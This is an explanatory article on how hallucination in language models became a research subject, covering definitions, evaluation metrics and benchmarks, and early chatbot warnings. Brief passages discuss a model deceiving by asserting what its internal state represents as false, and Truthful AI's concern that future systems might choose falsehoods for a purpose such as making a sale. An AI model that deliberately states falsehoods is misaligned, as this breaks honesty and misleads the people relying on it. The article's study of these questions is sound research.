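# How hallucination in language models became a major research subject

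## What hallucination is and how a language model produces it

In research on language models, hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source material given to the model does not support. A chatbot may cite a book that does not exist, and a summary of a news article may contain a date that is not in the article. The sentences around the error are usually grammatical and on topic, so the text gives a reader few signs that something is wrong. Researchers first recorded the problem as one defect among several in systems that translate, caption images or summarise documents, and it became a major research subject once chatbots reached the public. The term is still loosely defined. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) found a definition in only 44 of the 103 papers they examined for *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*.

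### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

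P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Developers set the parameters of this function in three main stages, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The first is pretraining on a very large body of text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. Formally, the procedure minimises the sum of −log P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}) over the corpus. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, therefore trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model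 to predict which response people prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make responses with high predicted scores more likely.

The pretraining formula contains no term for truth. Suppose a corpus has ten sentences about the opening of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, nine with the correct year, 1890, and one with 1882. The formula reaches its minimum when the model assigns 1890 a probability of 0.9 and 1882 a probability of 0.1. Random draws then produce the wrong year about one time in ten, in a sentence just as fluent as the correct one. If nine of the ten sentences had 1882 instead, the model would learn to give that year a probability of 0.9. The model will often produce a date even for a bridge whose opening date no document records, because the probabilities must add up to one and most of the tokens that fit after "The bridge opened in" are years. *Hallucination to Truth*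 (2025), a review of fact-checking research, states that models absorb inaccurate and fictional statements in training along with accurate ones, without an explicit mechanism for telling them apart.

A model can still store many facts, because accurate prediction of text about chemistry or geography requires them and correct statements about well-documented subjects tend to recur. Later training can also favour true answers, but only as far as the people who write and compare the responses can recognise them. In 2025, a team led by Adam Kalai argued on statistical grounds that pretraining makes some errors inevitable.

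Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that training also does not necessarily reward a summarisation system for keeping to the source article, because developers trained such systems to make each word of a human-written reference summary probable. The reference summaries in their study were the opening sentences of BBC news stories, and the systems had to produce them from the rest of the story. These sentences often contained true information that the rest of the story lacked, so training on them teaches a system to add details that are not in its source.

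### One summary under several definitions

A language model's output is faithful if it agrees with the source the model was given, and factual if it agrees with the world. An output can be one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a prompt with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The answer "Paris" is factual even though it contradicts the document, and the model would have had to answer "Mars" to be faithful.

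An invented example shows how much rides on the choice. Let the source be these four sentences:

> The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh. Its main structure is steel. Work began in 1882, and the bridge opened on 4 March 1890.

And let a model produce this summary:

> The Forth Bridge is a steel railway bridge west of Edinburgh that opened in 1882. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015. Gustave Eiffel designed it.

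The opening year contradicts the source. The UNESCO listing is true but isn't in the source. The attribution to Eiffel isn't in the source either, and it is false, because John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the bridge.

Maynez and colleagues sorted such errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the two terms their now standard definitions, which are based instead on the output's logical relation to the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. The year 1882 is intrinsic under both sets of definitions, but they classify some errors differently. One summary in the 2020 study called Sadiq Khan a "former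 London mayor". Maynez and colleagues labelled this intrinsic because its terms came from the article, although by their own account the article merely failed to confirm it. Under the 2022 definitions, such a claim is extrinsic.

Both of these schemes compare a model's output with its source. Huang and colleagues, writing about general-purpose chatbots, added a comparison with real-world facts. They separate factuality hallucination, which conflicts with those facts or cannot be verified against them, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradicts itself. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a single broad class for content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding.

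Bang and colleagues keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefine extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. They reject the world as a reference because, they argue, judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and at times controversial, whereas the input and the training data are fixed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the data include Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which no training text should describe.

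In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) require each evaluator to choose and state a reference world W (such as a document, a database or the state of a web page), the part of W that the model can see, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. A function T then marks each atomic claim c, a statement small enough to check on its own, as true, false or unknown. An output y in response to an input x contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y, so claims marked unknown do not count.

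| Definition | "opened in 1882" | "World Heritage Site in 2015" | "Gustave Eiffel designed it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Factuality | False | True | False |
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, factual | Extrinsic, not factual |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness and factuality hallucination | Neither, on a plain reading | Factuality hallucination |
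| Lamba and colleagues | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Borderline | Extrinsic, unless a training text supports it |
| Liu and colleagues, source as reference | Hallucination | Unknown, not counted | Unknown, not counted |
| Liu and colleagues, world as reference | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

Only the contradiction counts as a hallucination in every scheme. Most readers would call the Eiffel claim the worst of the three, but it is not a hallucination when the source is the sole reference and unknown claims do not count. To include it, an evaluator would have to treat anything missing from the source as false, which would make the UNESCO claim a hallucination too. The UNESCO claim is borderline for Bang and colleagues. Training data very probably support it, but one phrase in their definition of intrinsic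 hallucination also covers content that the input does not support. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, uses a stricter definition that counts even a true statement as a hallucination when no text in the training data supports it.

Researchers disagree about whether true additions are a fault. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) describe a real article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker", which a system summarized using "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". They hold that such background can help readers, and Maynez and colleagues accept factual additions that improve a summary. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature is more cautious, because nobody can verify the additions from the source. This caution seems right for a summary of a patient's records, where readers need to know that every line comes from the file, but excessive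 for a news digest.

### Questions without a source

Many questions to a chatbot, such as "Who designed the Forth Bridge?", come with no document. Researchers call such a question closed-book if the model also can't search and has to answer from its training alone. The answer then has no source text to be faithful to, so an evaluator has to check it against real-world facts or the training data.

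A model can also abstain by saying "I don't know" or something equivalent. Abstention prevents a false statement but, as Bang and colleagues note, does not enable the model to answer more questions correctly. It is useful only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong, which depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Such a model can still be wrong often, but its confidence indicates how often, so a developer could, for example, have it abstain whenever confidence falls below 80%.

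Liu and colleagues regard calibration as only part of the problem. They describe a software agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button it needs to press. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false claim, but the form still isn't sent. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on their definition, separates such errors by origin. Frontier models made few errors about what they could observe directly, but errors in memory and in working out the consequences of events persisted.

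### Outdated answers, misconceptions and deception

Many researchers would distinguish some false answers from hallucinations because of their origins. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was wrong, but it matched everything in the training data, so Bang and colleagues classify it as a failure of factuality only. Under a definition that compares answers with the current state of the world, it is a hallucination. The distinction matters for fixing errors because newer documents can correct an outdated answer, while an invented one may not come from any document.

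The definitions disagree in the same way about common misconceptions. Huang and colleagues list the statement that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as a factuality hallucination, since he improved on earlier designs. Bang and colleagues don't count output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and people have written that statement many times. Under their definition, a model that repeats it has accurately reproduced an error in its training data.

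To deceive, a model must present a statement as true while its internal state represents that statement as false or doubtful. A user can cause this by instructing the model to lie. Liu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "hallucination" for an incorrect internal picture of the world, and exclude cases in which training or prompting has produced confident answers despite internal uncertainty. Their formal test cannot tell these cases apart, because it examines only the claims in the output, and a lie and an honest error can consist of the same words. Elsewhere in the paper, they also allow that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. Distinguishing a lie from an honest error requires evidence from outside the answer, such as the model's internal activity or its answers to the same question under other instructions.

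### What a hallucination rate is a share of

A hallucination percentage means little unless the reader knows its denominator. The Forth Bridge summary contains six atomic claims, which cover the bridge's steel construction, railway use, location west of Edinburgh, opening year, UNESCO listing and designer. Two are false, which is 33% of all the claims and 67% of those the source does not support. An evaluator who counts whole summaries would record a rate of 100%.

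When a model declines many closed-book questions, its error rate is much lower across all questions than across the ones it attempts. Bang and colleagues put 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia to 13 models, and published the share of questions each model declined and the share of attempted answers that were wrong or unverifiable. Per 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, declined about 83 and answered 17, of which 8 were wrong or unverifiable. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, declined 4 and answered 96, of which 43 were wrong or unverifiable. The two models are included here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

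| Wrong answers as a share of | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers attempted | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| All questions | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 9.0% | 91.3% |

The first row gives the share of attempted answers that were wrong, and the two models are nearly equal on it. The second gives the share of all questions that received a false answer. GPT-4o's rate on this measure is more than five times that of Llama-3.1-8B, though it also answered about 53% of the questions correctly, against 9% for Llama. A model can bring this second rate down to zero by declining every question. The last row gives the proportion of failures that were false answers instead of abstentions.

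Studies can also appear to conflict because they count different units. Maynez and colleagues reported that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. A year later, Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and other entities in machine-written summaries and found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that were unsupported and not factual, so slightly over half of the unsupported entities were true. The two studies examined different systems, and the annotators in the earlier one judged whole summaries, so a summary with one false detail counted as erroneous however many true details it added.

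## Early work: errors in translation, captioning and summarisation, and the checks built for them

### Two meanings of one word

Computer scientists were using the word "hallucination" decades before chatbots, both for a program fault and for a useful technique. Writers disagree about who used it first. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues trace the earliest documented use to a 2000 paper on enlarging photographs of faces. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, a review of definitions from fourteen databases, start with the same paper and say the word's meaning was at first favourable and later became unfavourable. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found the unfavourable meaning in a technical report from 1982.

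That report, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, is John Tait's doctoral dissertation at Cambridge. It describes a program called Scrabble, which summarised short texts by comparing them with stored predictions about familiar topics. An earlier program, FRUMP, had also relied on expectations, and it sometimes treated them as fulfilled whatever the text said. Tait called this fault "the hallucination of matches", a phrase Pearson quotes. His main objection was that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty. He made an argument close to the modern case for abstention, that a program in that position would probably do better to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

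The favourable meaning appeared about three years later, in Mjolsness's thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986). Mjolsness wanted to clean up fingerprint images. Matching programs compare the points where ridges branch or end, but raw images contain many false branches and endings because sweat pores leave holes in ridges and stray marks join neighbouring ones. He planned to build a neural network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, and then to adjust it until a noisy print produced the nearest clean pattern. He called the production of stripes from random input "hallucination". He did not achieve a satisfactory network for full two-dimensional prints. Later accounts date the thesis to either 1985, when he submitted it, or 1986, the year on its title page.

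Baker and Kanade applied the word to surveillance images in *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), a conference paper that followed their 1999 technical report of the same name. Their program enlarged a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, 64 times as many pixels. For each new pixel, it searched a collection of sharp photographs for the face that looked most similar at that position when blurred, and copied the fine changes in brightness from it. It then computed an image that matched both the copied detail and the blurred original as closely as possible. They wrote that the additional pixels were "in effect, hallucinated". With enough training photographs, the method beat ordinary interpolation on almost every face they tested, but it did worse on a set of miscellaneous images, mostly outdoor scenes.

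Baker and Kanade also pointed out that enlarging the image added no new information, although a person asked to recognise the face would be much more confident with the sharper version. Researchers working on text later objected to the same increase in confidence without new evidence.

In a May 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) described neural language models that process text in sequence and keep a running record of what came before. One of them generated web addresses that did not exist, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues identify Karpathy's remark on this as the first use of "hallucinate" in the modern deep-learning era. The earlier documents show that the term is older than both this post and a 2018 translation paper by researchers working with Google, which journalists have often named as its origins. They also make it unlikely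 that the term's meaning shifted steadily from praise to criticism, because the oldest known use already referred to an error. Pearson concludes that computer scientists coined the term more than once.

### Fluent output about something else

Many specialists came to know "hallucination" as a term for an error through machine translation. Until the mid-2010s, most translation systems were statistical and assembled translations from stored phrase pairs. They often left unfamiliar words in the original language, so readers could see where the translation had failed. A neural translation system works like the language models described above, except that the probabilities also depend on the source sentence. If the source is unlike anything in the training data, the system can produce sentences that are likely in the target language but do not translate the source.

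Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles showed this in 2017. They trained German-to-English systems on separate kinds of text, including laws, medical documents, film subtitles and the Koran, and tested each system on the other kinds. The neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". According to Maleki and colleagues, Koehn and Knowles observed that neural output was often quite fluent yet entirely unrelated to the input. Their statistical systems also failed on unfamiliar text, but those failures were easier to see.

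In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues tried to provoke hallucinations in translation systems. They translated a sentence, inserted one token into the source and translated it again. They counted a hallucination when the first translation was acceptable and the second had almost no words in common with the human reference. One inserted token sometimes produced a sentence about something else. The experiment measured how fragile the systems were, not how often they fail on the sentences people ordinarily submit. Its criterion also missed smaller errors, so a translation with one wrong number would have passed. Pearson quotes the team's worry that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or give them false confidence in a very wrong translation.

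Sam Wiseman, Stuart Shieber and Alexander Rush studied errors of single facts in data-to-text generation, the task of turning a table into prose. For a 2017 study, they collected journalists' reports of professional basketball games with tables of the players' statistics, and trained neural models to write a report from a table. They built a program that extracted statements from the generated reports, such as that a given player scored 20 points, and looked each one up in the table. They also wrote a simple program that filled numbers into fixed sentence templates. Nearly all of the template program's statements matched the table, while the neural models made many false ones. Yet the best neural models scored higher on BLEU, the standard measure of quality in machine translation.

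### Why word-overlap scores missed the error

BLEU and ROUGE, the corresponding measure for summaries, compare a system's output with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Both count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 the shared pairs. Evaluators often report the result as an F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts. BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for lengths one to four, and combines the shares as a geometric mean:

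BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B penalises output that is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the human reference for an article about the Forth Bridge is "The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890", and two systems produce these summaries:

- False: "The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1882"
- True: "The railway crossing west of Edinburgh entered service in March 1890"

The false summary shares seven of its eight words with the reference, six of its seven two-word sequences, five of its six three-word sequences and four of its five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.5, and BLEU takes its fourth root, which is 0.84. The true summary shares only the words "the", "March" and "1890" and one two-word sequence. It shares no three-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero.

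| Measure | False summary | True summary |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0 |

BLEU's designers intended it to be averaged over many sentences, where harsh scores for individual paraphrases matter less, and evaluators can use a smoothing formula to avoid scores of zero. Additional references also help with paraphrases. None of these measures increases the penalty for a wrong year. Replacing one matching word in a 50-word summary lowers ROUGE-1 by about two percentage points, whether the replacement is a harmless synonym or the name of the wrong defendant.

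Statistical scores such as BLEU and ROUGE worked reasonably well for comparing older systems, which often left out content or garbled the word order. They became misleading once neural systems wrote fluent sentences in the style of the reference texts. In 2019 Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues at Salesforce reviewed how summarisation systems were evaluated and criticised the field for relying on ROUGE, which agreed only weakly with human judgements and did not test factual consistency. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later examined papers on hallucination published up to April 2024 and found that 35.2% of those that measured it still used statistical scores, while only 10.2% relied on human evaluation alone.

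### Counting objects in captions

Image captions offered an easier test, because many of the things a caption mentions are either in the picture or not. In 2018 Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. They used a public collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects from 80 categories, such as dogs, sofas and ovens. A program searches each generated caption for words that name one of these objects, with the help of a list of synonyms, and compares them with the objects that people marked or mentioned in their own captions. CHAIR then has two versions:

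CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

A model might caption a photograph of a kitchen with an oven and a sink as "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a refrigerator", and a photograph of a dog on a sofa as "A dog on a sofa". The refrigerator is hallucinated. It is one of the five objects mentioned, so CHAIRᵢ is 20%, and it appears in one of the two captions, so CHAIRₛ is 50%.

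Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning models with better scores on the usual overlap measures did not always hallucinate less. Training a model directly to raise one of those scores could even increase the number of objects it invented. For example, descriptions of kitchens often mention refrigerators, so a model that mentions one will match more reference captions on average, and the score has no specific penalty for mentioning a refrigerator that isn't there.

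CHAIR checks only for objects on its list, so it gives a perfect score to "A brown dog on a sofa" when the dog is white, and to a caption with the wrong number of dogs. A caption that says only "A room" also avoids a penalty. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report another criticism, that the results are unstable because CHAIR relies on complicated hand-written rules to match words to objects.

### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

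Current vision-language models, which accept images and text together, can answer questions about an X-ray or explain a diagram even when they have not been given the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested this in *Mirage* (2026), a Stanford University preprint, by submitting 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without any image. They called a response a mirage if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the image was missing. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly put in prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

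The team asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that it had not received, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

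A model in this state can still answer many benchmark questions correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This ratio is somewhat too high because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of questions correctly with images and 44% (456 of 1,042) without them, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would get about 20% right, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%.

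The questions contain much of the missing information. The team removed the images from the training set of a large chest X-ray test and trained a small text-only model on what was left. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had practised on more than half a million questions from the same source, so the result is evidence about the test but little evidence about radiology. In an interview with Tangermann in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, Mohammad Asadi attributed such scores to patterns in the questions and to general statistics about how common each condition is.

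Asadi's team then tried to repair three of the tests by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each test remained.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
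| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1's new score on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how the team chose the questions. They deleted every question the model had previously answered correctly, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would now score zero. The new scores therefore show how often an image turns a wrong answer into a right one. By that measure, the models made real use of the images in MMMU-Pro but little use of those in MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

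They also distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their usage, a hallucination adds an unsupported detail to a real task, such as a false citation in an essay, whereas a mirage assumes an input that does not exist and builds the whole answer on it. They add that a mirage can lead to a correct answer. The distinction helps engineers, who can prevent some mirages by checking that an image has arrived. But under the definitions of faithfulness used elsewhere in the field, a mirage is an extreme case of unfaithful output, and every object in it would count as hallucinated under CHAIR.

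The harder case is a model that receives an image and ignores it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. Similar answers suggest that the model ignored the image, but they don't prove it. Asked about the colour of a banana, a model would probably answer "yellow" either way, even if it had used the picture. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as an indirect label, and test whether the model's internal activity contains the same information.

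### Checking whether the source entails the summary

To check a summary, researchers needed a way to compare whole statements, rather than a short list of objects, with an article that might express the same facts in other words. This need was clear by 2018, when Ziqiang Cao and colleagues found fabricated facts in a large minority of the summaries from a leading system. They tried to prevent such errors by extracting short factual descriptions from the article and giving them to the summarisation model along with the text.

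Other researchers checked summaries with entailment classifiers. These take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise is the source article and the hypothesis is a summary sentence, a contradiction corresponds to an intrinsic hallucination, and a hypothesis left open corresponds to an extrinsic one. In a 2020 study of BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores agreed better with human judgements of faithfulness than ROUGE did. They also found that models with extensive pretraining wrote more faithful summaries than models without it.

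Kryściński and colleagues built one of the first checkers of this kind, FactCC, in 2019. They had few real summaries with labelled errors, so they made training data from sentences in news articles. To create consistent examples, they translated sentences into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning. To create inconsistent ones, they swapped a name, number, date or pronoun for another, or added or removed a negation. For example, "the bridge opened on 4 March 1890" might become "the bridge opened on 4 March 1882". They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using the full article as context. This training prepared FactCC well for errors like the changed date, but much less well for summaries that credit one person with another's action or present a possibility as a fact.

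SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues introduced in 2021, addressed a mismatch of length. Researchers had trained most entailment classifiers on pairs of single sentences, and these did poorly when the premise was a whole article. SummaC splits both texts into sentences and computes an entailment score E for every pair. For each summary sentence j, its simplest version keeps the highest score that any source sentence i gives it, and then averages over the N sentences of the summary:

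score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

The following scores are invented to show the calculation for the Forth Bridge source text:

| Summary sentence | "The Forth Bridge carries a railway …" | "Its main structure is steel." | "Work began in 1882, and the bridge opened on 4 March 1890." | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge carries trains. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| The Forth Bridge is made of steel. | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
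| The Forth Bridge opened in 1882. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.49. The false opening year correctly gets a low score. The true sentence about steel loses points because "Its main structure is steel" does not name the bridge on its own. Any claim that rests on two separate source sentences has the same problem. The average also hides isolated errors in longer summaries. For example, if nine supported sentences each score 0.95 and one invented sentence scores 0.05, the average is 0.86.

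An entailment checker also gives a low score to the true UNESCO listing, so its score can't serve as a measure of factuality.

### Asking questions of both texts

Another approach is to turn the summary into questions and check whether the answers in the source match those in the summary. Two methods introduced in 2020 do this, FEQA by Esin Durmus, He He and Mona Diab, and QAGS by Alex Wang, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis.

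For the summary sentence "The Forth Bridge opened in 1882", the procedure runs as follows:

1. A program selects a name, date or noun phrase from the summary, here "1882".
2. A question-generation model writes a question with that answer: "When did the Forth Bridge open?"
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source and finds "4 March 1890".
4. The program compares the two answers, usually by the words they share. Here they share none, so the score is zero.

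FEQA compares the answer a question-answering model finds in the source with the phrase selected from the summary. QAGS has the model answer from both the source and the summary, then compares the two answers. Unlike a bare entailment score, these methods let a person see the problem, because their output includes a question with two conflicting answers.

Comparing the answers has some of the same weaknesses as measuring word overlap. If the summary had correctly stated "1890", the source's answer "4 March 1890" would share only one of its three words, giving an F1 score of 0.5. The generated questions can also miss errors. From the false sentence "The Forth Bridge did not open in 1890", a program might generate "When did the Forth Bridge not open?", receive an answer containing "1890" from the source, and record a match. The Eiffel example can fail when the question is answered from the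 source. The source does not name a designer, so a question-answering model should report that it cannot answer "Who designed the Forth Bridge?", but it may still return some name from the text.

Errors also accumulate across the steps. If question generation, answering and comparison each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all three work for only 73% of the questions. This method also needs at least two models, while an entailment checker needs one, so checking a large number of summaries with questions takes a lot of compute.

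### Language models as judges

Large language models made it possible to ask a general-purpose model whether a response agrees with its source. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, uses this method. Each test item contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents come from fields such as medicine, law and finance and can be many pages long. Judge models first disqualify any response that doesn't adequately answer the request, so that a model can't score well with a safe but useless sentence. They then check whether the document supports the response. DeepMind used judges from three companies and averaged their verdicts, because a model may favour text that resembles its own.

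Vectara, a company that sells document search, has published a hallucination leaderboard since November 2023. Each model summarises the same set of documents, and a classifier that Vectara trained checks whether each summary is consistent with its document. The classifier is closer to the entailment checkers than to a chatbot acting as judge. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries it marks as inconsistent, and the leaderboard also lists how often each model produced a summary at all. In late 2025 Vectara replaced its mostly short documents with a longer and more varied set, on which models generally had higher rates. Comparing old rates with new ones therefore can't show whether models have improved or got worse.

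Both projects measure faithfulness to a supplied document. A model at the top of either list may still invent an answer to a closed-book question, and researchers test for that separately with benchmarks such as TruthfulQA.

Low rates are also difficult to measure with an imperfect judge. Imagine a judge that detects 80% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. If a model's true hallucination rate is 3%, the judge will report

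0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.3%

and two thirds of the summaries it flags will be faithful. A model with a true rate of 1% will receive a reported rate of 5.8%. The first model hallucinates three times as often as the second, but the published rates differ by only a quarter. Small gaps near the top of a leaderboard may reflect the judge's mistakes more than the models' behaviour. The remedy is to have people label a sample of the same outputs and to publish the judge's error rates beside the results.

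### How much attention the problem received

The studies above show that specialists in translation, captioning and summarisation took hallucination seriously before ChatGPT, although it is often described as a minor concern in that period. Between 2017 and 2020 they documented the error in all three tasks, showed that the usual scores missed it and built several kinds of replacement. Tait had made the central objection in 1982. But the concern remained within computer science. Maleki and colleagues, who searched publications from 2013 onwards, found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination in other fields before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022.

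The description fits the papers on general-purpose language models much better. In the 2019 paper on GPT-2, researchers at OpenAI reported that the model's summaries often confused details, such as how many cars had been in a crash, but did not discuss the problem further. They presented their best-known sample, an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, as an example of coherent writing. The model was supposed to invent the story, much as Baker and Kanade had intended invention in their work.

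OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper had a section on limitations. For text generation, the researchers listed repetition, loss of coherence over long passages, self-contradiction and sentences that did not follow from what came before. They discussed false statements mainly in an experiment that tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They noted that factual errors could reveal that a machine had written an article, because the model had no access to the events behind the headline. The paper's discussion of misinformation concerned people who might use the model to deceive others.

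The difference arose partly because translation and summarisation researchers always had a source to compare with the output. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built to continue almost any text, often with no source. CHAIR and the entailment and question-answering checkers could not score an answer without a source.

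## How public chatbots, court cases and false citations made the problem urgent

### Warnings before ChatGPT

In July 2021 Facebook, now Meta, released BlenderBot 2, a research chatbot that could search the internet during a conversation. The company warned that the system was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". This definition depends on whether a statement is true, not on whether it matches a source.

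Three months later, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Truthful AI* that society should hold AI systems to explicit standards of truthfulness. They called a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. They preferred truthfulness because outsiders can check a system's statements more easily than its beliefs. They also worried that if developers demanded honesty but rewarded useful falsehoods, training could produce systems that believed the falsehoods.

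Since no system can be right every time, they suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that systems of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Giving the wrong opening year for the Forth Bridge might be negligent, while giving the wrong year for an obscure footbridge might not. The requirements would become stricter as systems improved. Certification bodies would test systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements. They also warned that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

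Thirteen months before ChatGPT appeared, Evans and colleagues were mainly concerned about future systems that would choose false statements for a purpose, such as making a sale. They considered the text AI systems produced in 2021 relatively unimportant to society, and hoped that early work would prevent people from setting rules "in reaction to a hot-button issue of the day".

Google's researchers turned the same concern into a measurement in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a family of conversational models with up to 137 billion parameters. Their groundedness score covers only responses that make claims about the outside world:

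groundedness = responses whose claims an authoritative source supports / all responses that make claims about the outside world

If 40 of 100 responses make such claims and sources support 30 of them, groundedness is 75%. The other 60 responses don't affect the score, so a model that mostly makes small talk can still do well. Making the model larger improved the general quality of its conversation but did less for factual grounding. Fine-tuning it on examples labelled by people and giving it access to tools such as a search system helped considerably more. Almost a year before ChatGPT was released, Google had identified factual errors as a problem that scale alone might not solve. But few people outside the company had used LaMDA, so its errors attracted little public attention.

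### Galactica and ChatGPT

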